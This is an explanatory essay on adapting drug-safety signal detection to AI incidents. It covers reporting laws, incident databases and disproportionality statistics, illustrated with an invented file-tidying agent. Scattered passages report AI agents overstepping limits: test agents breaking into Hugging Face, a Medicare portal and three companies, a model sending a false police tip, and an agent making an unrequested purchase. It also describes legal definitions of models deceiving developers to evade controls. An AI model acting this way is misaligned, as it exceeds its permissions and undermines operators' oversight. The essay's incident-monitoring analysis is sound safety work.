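# Signal detection for AI hazards: deciding when scattered minor incidents justify intervention

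## Why counts of AI incidents do not show danger by themselves

In drug safety, signal detection means that regulators and manufacturers search reports of suspected harm for hazards that nobody has yet established. *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a handbook from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), explains that this is needed because most new drugs are approved after a few thousand patients have taken them, too few to reveal every rare reaction. AI developers also test their systems before release, but people then use them in ways that no tester tried.

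A hypothetical company releases an AI agent that tidies users' files, and in one month five users complain that it deleted something they wanted to keep. All five got their files back. Any of them may have forgotten an instruction they gave, so no single complaint proves a fault. If the fault is real and the company waits for proof, the agent will eventually delete something that has no backup. But withdrawing the agent over a coincidence would deprive users of a useful tool and make staff take the next alarm less seriously. Medicines regulators routinely face this choice, and since the 1960s they have developed definitions and statistics to help them make it.

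### Signals and proof

The CIOMS working group defined a signal as information, from one or more sources, that points to a possible causal association between a treatment and one or more events. The association can be entirely new, or the information can reveal something new about one that is already known. Someone must also judge the association "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A signal is therefore a reason to check. CIOMS calls a cluster like the five complaints a "message", not a signal, until an initial evaluation shows that it deserves further work. Checking may then verify the signal, refute it or leave it indeterminate. A refuted signal returns to the observations that staff continue to watch.

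No fixed number of reports marks the threshold for an investigation. CIOMS gives the example of three or more cases of a reaction that almost never occurs in the general population as a possible signal. The AI equivalent might be an agent that sends a user's money to a stranger without being told to. This has few innocent explanations, so three solid cases would justify an investigation. But many people are distressed whether or not they use a chatbot, so even several hundred reports of distress among users could leave the chatbot's contribution unclear.

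Statistics help analysts find signals in large collections of reports, but CIOMS warns that an unusual number of reports does not establish cause. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Early analyses found disproportionately many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among statin users. An investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration and population studies by other researchers found no increase in risk.

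### Three factors behind a report count

Much of the raw material of signal detection consists of spontaneous reports, the accounts of suspected harm that users, professionals or companies send in outside any planned study. Three quantities determine how many of them to expect:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of reporting

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, such as sessions, users or miles. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The probability of reporting is the share of those harms that somebody notices, attributes to the product and reports. Only the harm rate measures how dangerous the product is in use, but a count of incidents also depends on exposure and the probability of reporting.

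The figures below, all invented, extend the case of the file-tidying agent.

| Month | Sessions | Unwanted deletions per 10,000 sessions | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 500,000 | 2 | 5% | 5 |
| Use doubles, reporting rises by half | 1,000,000 | 2 | 7.5% | 15 |
| Harm rate triples | 500,000 | 6 | 5% | 15 |
| Harm rate doubles, reporting halves | 500,000 | 4 | 2.5% | 5 |

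When use doubles and the share of incidents reported rises by half, reports triple (2 × 1.5 = 3) even though each session is as safe as before. A tripling of the harm rate produces the same 15 reports. The last row is more worrying for a safety team because the agent has become twice as harmful, but the count hasn't changed because users report a smaller share of incidents.

Swings in reporting of this kind are common in medicine. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* repeats an estimate that British patients and clinicians report about 10% of serious drug reactions and 2–4% of the others. The share also changes over time. Britain collects its reports through the Yellow Card Scheme, and *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), by Jeremy Metters and his steering committee, gives the scheme's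 history. Reports rose in the mid-1970s after the heart drug practolol was withdrawn, a safety bulletin was launched and a yellow reminder page was added to doctors' prescription pads. They rose again in 1986, when the card itself went into the pads, and fell in the early 1990s, possibly because family doctors had less time. None of these explanations involves medicines becoming more or less harmful. Reports jumped again in 2000 alongside a meningitis C vaccination campaign for everyone under 18, which rapidly increased exposure. Publicity also raises reporting. Hammad and colleagues list news coverage, social media, lawsuits and regulatory action among the things that shift it, an effect known as stimulated reporting.

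AI incident databases have the same weakness, and it is worse because most of them depend on what journalists choose to cover. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that these databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents.

Reports of an AI harm can increase even as its rate falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It defines the harm as a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor rose nearly tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary, one individual case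 remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Using company and survey data, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million over the same period, while conversations in which the harm could have occurred rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The estimated share of these conversations that were harmful therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

The estimate is rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market, and because the apparent improvement comes largely from OpenAI's own grading of its models' replies. When they simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight went to growing use with falling harm per use, 10% to rising harm per use, and 32% to trends too weak to classify. An average over all users could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers or on companion apps. Even with a falling rate, an additional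 1.6 million conversations went wrong in 2025, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### Expected counts, false alarms and misses

Even a perfectly reported count must be compared with the expected count, which is the number of events that would occur if the product added no risk. People lose files without any help from AI, and some of them will blame the agent if they used it that day. Suppose, in the invented case, that such losses would produce two complaints a month at the present level of use and reporting, and that the company has received five. Dividing the observed rate by the expected rate gives the relative risk, here 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The comparison is fair only if both numbers come from the same reporting channel, because a company that compares readily reported complaints with an underreported baseline will overestimate the risk.

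Small counts vary widely by chance, so a relative risk of 2.5 can appear even when the underlying risk has not changed. If complaints arrive independently and average two a month, chance alone will produce five or more in about one month out of nineteen. A company that investigates whenever it receives five or more complaints in a month therefore accepts a false alarm rate (the probability that a monitor signals when the risk has not risen) of about 5%.

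The opposite error is a miss, when the risk has risen but the monitor raises no alarm. Power is the probability of detecting an increase of a given size. If the agent doubles the risk, the average becomes four complaints a month, and the five-complaint rule detects the change in only 37% of months. Lowering the threshold to four complaints raises the power to 57% and the false alarm rate to 14%. With the same data, the company can't raise the power without also raising the false alarm rate.

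With ten times as many sessions, the expected count is 20, and a threshold of 28 complaints detects a doubled risk 98% of the time with a false alarm rate of about 5%. When a harm is rare and the product is lightly used, no threshold makes both false alarms and missed risks unlikely, so whoever sets it has to decide which error would be worse.

False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. A company that applies the five-complaint rule every month for a year has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm from a harmless agent. Sequential tests are designed to solve this problem. A company that applies the same rule to a hundred separate harms should expect about five false alarms every month. All these figures assume that complaints are independent, which is not true when a single faulty update hits thousands of users on the same afternoon.

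### Looking for the unexpected and following a known harm

Safety teams use incident reports for screening and tracking, which need different data. In screening, a team looks across many products and kinds of harm for a combination nobody predicted. In tracking, the team names a harm in advance and follows its rate over time.

Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025) note in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* that screening must be able to pick up unanticipated effects of almost any kind, which leaves little room to tailor the analysis to each one. Screening needs a large pool of reports that describe different products in a common vocabulary. It does not need exposure figures, because analysts can compare a harm's share of the reports about one product with its share of the reports about other products. This comparison, called disproportionality,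 does not show how often the harm occurs.

Screening also produces many false leads. In a European pilot that Norén and colleagues describe, reviewers examined around 500 statistical signals from British primary care records. They closed more than 400 at the first review. They then assessed a small subset of the rest more fully and found delayed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, but no new adverse reaction. A company that screens its AI incidents will need to budget for people to do this sorting.

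Tracking a known harm requires less breadth than looking for new ones, but much better measurement. It needs a case definition (a written rule for which events count as the harm), data on exposure, an expected count and reasonably steady reporting. US vaccine programmes work this way when they monitor prespecified health outcomes in near real time. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for AI in which the analyst must state who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm and over what period. They concede that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm, so a team that tracks only the harms it has already named can measure those well and still miss a new one.

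### From thalidomide to AI

Systematic spontaneous reporting began after the thalidomide disaster, which individual doctors noticed before any institution did. A German firm first sold thalidomide, a sedative, in 1956, and the drug reached Britain in 1958. Its promoters recommended it for morning sickness. According to Metters's committee, the first babies with malformed limbs appeared in German reports in 1959, and the manufacturer rejected suggestions that its drug was responsible. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in 1961 the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally present in about 1.5% of babies, had affected up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide. McBride could see this relative risk of about 13 because he had a group of exposed patients and a normal rate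 to compare them with, and a count of reports provides neither. The drug was withdrawn in Germany and Britain within a week of each other at the end of that year, but an estimated 10,000 children worldwide were eventually born with the condition.

In May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chair of Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of "any untoward condition in a patient" that might result from a medicine. He promised confidentiality and did not ask for proof of cause. The reply-paid cards were yellow, so the scheme became known as the Yellow Card Scheme. It had received more than 750,000 reports by its fiftieth anniversary, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. The World Health Organization started an international programme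 in 1968 with ten member countries. The programme had 165 members in 2019, according to *WHODrug*, an account of its drug dictionary.

Regulators have acted on incident reports before the science was settled, and have sometimes reversed their decisions. The antipsychotic sertindole left the British market in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac death and returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

In 2021, Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for similar monitoring of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) worked out an early and fairly detailed version in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. They would carry over five practices: evaluation after approval, case reporting open to anyone in contact with the system, standard vocabularies, assessment of cause, and publication of known harms. To assess cause, doctors stop the suspected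 drug and sometimes give it again. With an AI system, investigators would try to reproduce the error and then remove components one at a time to find the one responsible, which is often easier and safer than experimenting on a patient.

Balendran and colleagues also note that AI systems differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. Developers can update an AI system far more easily than a manufacturer can reformulate a drug, and the system's performance depends on the workflow and software around it as well as on the people it serves. Their proposal does not specify how many reports, for a given amount of use, should prompt a response. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) extended the idea beyond medicine and argued for government-run adverse event reporting for AI. Reporting laws now require some developers to disclose serious incidents.

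Collecting reports is easier than interpreting them. To be useful, the borrowed methods would have to let the company with the file-tidying agent work out which row of the table it is in when its complaints go from 5 to 15. The company would need exposure data for each version of the agent, some check on whether users have become more willing to complain, and an expected count from a source other than the complaints. It would also need the answer before it replaces the model, with error rates that the people relying on that answer have agreed to in advance. A company that chooses its alert threshold after the complaints arrive can always find one that lets it carry on. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint on medical software, recommends that developers should write down the baseline, the alert thresholds, the people responsible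 and the criteria for rolling a system back before they deploy it.

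## Collecting reports: what current AI incident systems capture

An alert threshold works only if the reports behind it describe the same kind of event. Drug regulators therefore require each report to include an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Trained coders then translate the reporter's words into the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a vocabulary that regulators and drug companies share, so that reports describing the same reaction in different words are counted together. For example, "heart attack" becomes "myocardial infarction", which is grouped under coronary artery disorders and, one level higher, under cardiac disorders. An analyst who suspects a wider problem can move up a level and count all the coronary artery disorders together.

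A useful AI report needs much the same items. The right-hand column below applies them to the file-tidying agent, with invented details.

| Item | Drug report | Report on the file-tidying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Drug name, dose, sometimes batch number | Agent name and model version |
| Setting | Illness treated, other drugs taken | Home or office use, folders the agent could open |
| Date | Day the reaction began | Day the file disappeared, and day the user noticed |
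| Harm | MedDRA term | "Unwanted deletion", under a written case definition |
| Severity | Whether the patient died or went into hospital, for example | File restored, file lost, or file lost with further damage |
| Duplicate check | Patient's age, sex and initials, case number | Session number, scrambled to protect the user |

Analysts who don't know which version was involved will mix reports about a faulty release with reports about the sound one it replaced. A wrong date leads to the same mistake. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. An analyst who files the event under October will look for the fault in software from the wrong month.

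Inconsistent labels can hide a cluster. Suppose staff at the invented company file two of the five complaints under "data loss", two under "ignored instructions" and one under "user error". No category reaches the threshold of five, so nobody investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, hosts several classification schemes, and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole archive. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety may be useful, because different schemes help answer different questions. That is reasonable for research, but counting a harm across companies requires one scheme that everybody uses. The scheme also has to stay fairly stable so that analysts can compare counts from year to year.

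Repeated reports make incidents hard to count. One deletion can produce a complaint, a forum post and a news story, which an analyst should count as one incident. But a single faulty update can delete files for a thousand people, and Sidhu and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such repeats are one incident or many. A report could include two ID numbers, one for the affected session and one for the suspected common fault, so analysts can count either.

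### What the reporting laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already applies, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, but summaries differ on when its reporting duty starts. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, gives 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

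All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three also use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
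- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
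- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73), to report "serious incidents". The term means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties on which Article 73 depends. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National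 Law Review, July 2026).

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief forms | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, probably from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief forms | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
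| EU Article 55, in force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the state laws give developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The ordinary state deadlines all start when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. A company with weak monitoring can therefore report an incident months after it happened without breaking the law.

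The reports will contain little detail. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same contents for Illinois. Of the six items in the first table, only the date has its own field. The only required information about setting is a yes-or-no answer about internal use. The laws do not require a version number, a coded harm, a severity grade or anything that would help staff match duplicates. The state offices could add such fields when they design their forms.

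Few outsiders will see even these reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests. California's office may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may be redacted if companies claim trade secrecy. The public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes anonymised records of individual drug reports, so outside researchers can run their own screens, which they can't do with a yearly summary.

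Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to California and New York. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they don't have to review those from the public.

### Minor events fall below the thresholds

None of these laws would require anyone to report that the agent deleted files belonging to five people, who all got them back. Signal detection relies on such minor events because they are common enough to count.

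Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent runs a million sessions a month and makes 200 unwanted deletions. One deletion in 10,000 leads to an injury, perhaps because a carer loses a medication schedule, so injuries average one every 50 months. A faulty update then triples the deletion rate. If users report 5% of deletions, complaints rise from about 10 a month to 30, and the company can notice within weeks. Injuries rise to an average of 0.72 a year, so a regulator who hears only about injuries has a 49% chance of hearing nothing in the first year after the update. If an injury does happen, the developer must still decide whether a bad deletion counts as "loss of control", a term that neither California nor New York defines.

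Events far more alarming than a lost file have also fallen below reporting thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Three of the state's four reporting triggers require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the fourth requires a developer to know too much in advance. A company may not be able to tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous until somebody investigates. The EU's reporting duty is also uncertain. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates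 AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

The laws also leave out many products. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on training computation cannot account for agents, because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. When a company builds an agent on a freely downloadable model, the model's developer may never learn about the agent's failures.

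A 72-hour reporting deadline makes sense for emergencies, but a state emergency office shouldn't have to receive every complaint about a deleted file that quickly. European drug rules give companies 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one, so regulators still receive the minor cases. None of the AI laws has a similar slower channel for reporting minor harms.

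### Databases built from the news

Anyone studying smaller AI incidents must therefore rely mainly on public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. This definition is much wider than the legal ones and includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Volunteers can submit cases, and a public leaderboard encourages them to do so. The database held 1,597 incidents in late July 2026.

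The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news reports and classifies them mostly by machine. It added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so a near miss can qualify for the first database without meeting that definition. Adding the two totals would therefore make little sense.

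Because both draw mainly on the news, they record unusual failures better than routine ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. A safety team would want to know how often agents make unrequested purchases, but such purchases stop being news once they are familiar. Journalists also lack most of the technical record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public data leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which investigators may need to find the cause of an incident.

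Company filings do little to fill the gap. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated from 2019 to 2026, to companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 12 months after the incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) appeared in recognisable form. For three more, the filings mentioned a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without properly describing the event. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about a similar technology or kind of harm, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing related.

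The few cases that appeared mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. To check whether their keyword searches had missed any disclosures, the researchers read the full filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found none.

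The result is weak evidence about whether companies broke the law, because securities rules require them to disclose what matters to investors, and most AI incidents cost a large company very little. The sample is also narrow, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents and every case had already attracted public attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies an easier test to a larger set of incidents, counting a match if a company's filings mention the type of risk involved. Even when a mention of any kind of AI harm counted, 26% of incidents had no match. An analyst cannot reconstruct a list of incidents from either kind of disclosure.

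Companies also exchange some information privately. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it would not include a rise in deleted files. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

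### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI proposed seven changes in September 2026, of which the most important for signal detection is making near misses reportable. If the file-tidying agent tries to erase a folder that has no backup and a permission check stops it, nobody loses anything, but the attempt reveals the same fault as a successful deletion. Near misses are usually more common than harms, so a monitor that counts them has more power to detect a change. The counts need careful interpretation, though, because a company that installs a better permission check will record more blocked deletions even as its users become safer.

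GovAI would also extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where a company may run its most capable models before anyone outside has access. It wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. Both would help with the problem Ezell and colleagues identify, since investigators can't recover a log that the company has deleted. The brief also recommends trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Finally, it proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and plans to fix the failures. Regulators would check that the plans were carried out, and the lessons would be shared with other developers.

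A month later, in October 2026, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to do so. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents.

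Those practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause. They also offer channels for sharing the results.

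This is much closer to what signal detection needs than the state laws are, because a report can come before any harm. But the practices are voluntary, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. The definition is also better suited to agents that cross a boundary than to agents that do permitted work badly. The file-tidying agent has permission to delete files, so deleting ones the user wanted is probably not a control incident, however many people complain.

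### The costs of asking for more

If the invented company received 20,000 minor complaints a month and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 22 full-time staff just to read them. Automatic monitoring reduces the work but cannot replace people's reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A regulator that demanded every complaint from every developer would soon have a backlog, and an urgent report could sit in it unread.

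Reports also create legal risk for the people who write them. A good report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Company lawyers will therefore prefer short, vague reports, which are the least useful for finding a cause. A safe harbour could help, but a broad one would let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting its own failure first. A narrower one would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and facts available to anyone who has been hurt.

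The hardest problem for the statistics is that companies differ in how openly they report incidents. If two companies' agents each cause 400 unwanted deletions a month, but one company reports 200 of them and the other 20, the first looks ten times as dangerous, and journalists and regulators may treat it that way. Arnold and Llerena expect voluntary reporting to bring open companies more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. Current practice varies widely. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

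A common reporting duty would narrow these differences if regulators audited some companies' logs to see what the companies left out. It need not require a separate report for every minor event. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies anonymise and aggregate them. For minor harms, each developer could send a monthly table of event counts by harm, severity grade and model version, along with the number of sessions. The company would keep the individual records in case a count looked wrong. Serious incidents and near misses would still need full reports, on the short deadlines that the state laws already set. Regulators would also need a sample of complaints in users' own words to catch harms that the table does not name.

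## Screening reports for harms that one system attracts too often

Drug regulators already have more reports than their staff could read closely, and an AI regulator would too if it collected every minor incident. The US Food and Drug Administration's database held about 18.3 million separate reports from mid-2009 to September 2025, according to *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, an analysis of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Analysts use disproportionality to decide which reports to read first.

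### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical AI registry of 10,000 reports, 500 concern an agent called system X. Twenty of those 500 describe unrequested actions, such as a purchase the user never asked for. Of the 9,500 reports about other systems, 95 describe unrequested actions.

| | Unrequested actions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 20 (a) | 480 (b) | 500 |
| Other systems | 95 (c) | 9,405 (d) | 9,500 |
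| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

Unrequested actions make up 4% of the reports about X (20 of 500) and 1% of the reports about other systems. An analyst can make this comparison without knowing how much people use X, because all of X's harms arise from the same body of use. If use doubles, the 20 reports of unrequested actions and the 480 other reports both double, and the share stays at 4%. The share also stays the same if X's users become twice as willing to report every kind of harm, but it rises if they become more willing to report unrequested actions in particular.

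The comparison doesn't measure how safe X is overall. If X caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals, each harm would still make up the usual share of its reports, and none would stand out. If X's developer fixed the faults behind half of the 480 other reports, the share about unrequested actions would rise to 7.7% (20 of 260), even though X took no more of those actions than before.

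### Four measures of the excess

Analysts mostly use four statistics. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives their formulas and customary thresholds.

| Measure | What it compares | Usual threshold | System X (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | Share of X's reports ÷ share of other systems' reports | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, 3 or more reports | 4.0, chi-squared 37.6, 20 reports |
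| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, 3 or more reports | 4.1 (2.5 to 6.7) |
| Information component (IC) | Base-2 logarithm of observed ÷ expected reports | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | 1.7 after shrinkage (lower end 1.0) |
| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | Observed ÷ expected reports, adjusted using every pair in the database | Lower end of 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the whole registry |

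The PRR, the simplest measure, is 4% ÷ 1% = 4.0. Its accompanying chi-squared statistic measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the system and the harm were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in 22. Here chi-squared is 37.6, or 35.0 with Yates's correction, an adjustment for small counts that Cutroneo and colleagues include in the rule.

The ROR compares odds instead of shares. The odds of an unrequested action are 20 to 480 among X's reports and 95 to 9,405 among the others, so the ROR is (20 × 9,405) ÷ (480 × 95) = 4.1. The two ratios are close because the harm makes up a small share of the reports in both groups. To get the 95% interval, the analyst takes the square root of 1/20 + 1/480 + 1/95 + 1/9,405, which is 0.25. Multiplying this by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a factor of 1.63. Dividing and multiplying the ROR by that factor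 gives an interval of 2.5 to 6.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 20.

To calculate the IC, the analyst first works out an expected count. Unrequested actions account for 115 of the 10,000 reports, so X would have 500 × 115 ÷ 10,000 = 5.75 of them if it were typical of the registry. It has 20, or 3.5 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the registry average includes X's own reports. An IC of 1 means twice the expected count, and an IC of 2 means four times.

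The EBGM starts from the same observed and expected counts. Software calculates their ratio for every pair of product and harm in the database, then fits a distribution to all the ratios to estimate how much of the variation is chance. It uses that distribution to pull each ratio towards the typical value, strongly when the count is small and hardly at all when it is large. This gives each pair its own distribution of plausible ratios, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution. Calculating it for X takes more than a single table, because the result depends on all the other pairs.

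Specialists call a pair that passes one of these thresholds a "signal of disproportionate reporting". "Flag" is a safer word, because "signal" ordinarily implies that someone has judged the pair worth checking, and nobody has done that yet.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose another pair in the registry has only two reports, against an expected count of 0.1. Its raw ratio is 20, far above the 3.5 for system X. If the registry contained 2,000 pairs with that expected count and no system had an unusual problem, chance alone would give about nine of them two or more reports, and a list sorted by raw ratio would put those nine at the top. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, a plan for monitoring multiple sclerosis drugs, warns of this problem and recommends shrinkage, which pulls a ratio back towards 1 when there is little evidence for it.

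A common way to do this is to add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count, as in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug:

shrunken IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

Shrinkage reduces the ratio for the pair with two reports from 20 to 2.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 4. It barely changes the better-supported ratio for System X, which is now 20.5 ÷ 6.25, or about 3.3, giving the IC of 1.7.

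*Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* gives a Bayesian justification for the added halves, applied to drugs taken together. The analyst assumes that the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with a mean equal to the expected count multiplied by an unknown true ratio. Before seeing the reports, the analyst gives that ratio a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, so its average is 1, meaning no excess. After the reports are counted, the ratio has a gamma distribution with parameters observed + 0.5 and expected + 0.5, and its average is (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5).

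The 95% interval for the ratio comes from the same distribution. For the pair with two reports, the interval starts at about 0.7, so the analyst does not flag the pair. For system X, it starts at about 2.0, which is an IC of 1.0.

Shrinkage also helps with a harm that only one system causes, which is what a screen for new AI failures should catch. Suppose three of X's 500 reports describe a harm that appears nowhere else in the registry. Calculating the PRR or ROR then requires dividing by zero. Analysts often avoid this by adding 0.5 to all four cells, but Hammad and colleagues warn that the adjustment can inflate the result. Here it produces an ROR of about 134. The shrunken ratio is only 5.4, but its interval starts at 1.3, so three reports are still enough for a flag.

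### How a rival's reports can hide a problem

All these statistics use other systems' reports as the baseline, so a surge of reports about one system can hide a fault in another. Suppose, in the invented registry, that a video of a rival agent making unwanted purchases spreads online and 500 more people report unrequested actions by that rival. System X still has 20 reports of unrequested actions, but the other systems now have 595 out of 10,000 reports, or 5.95%, and X's PRR falls from 4.0 to 0.67. An analyst who saw only the new figure might think X was unusually safe.

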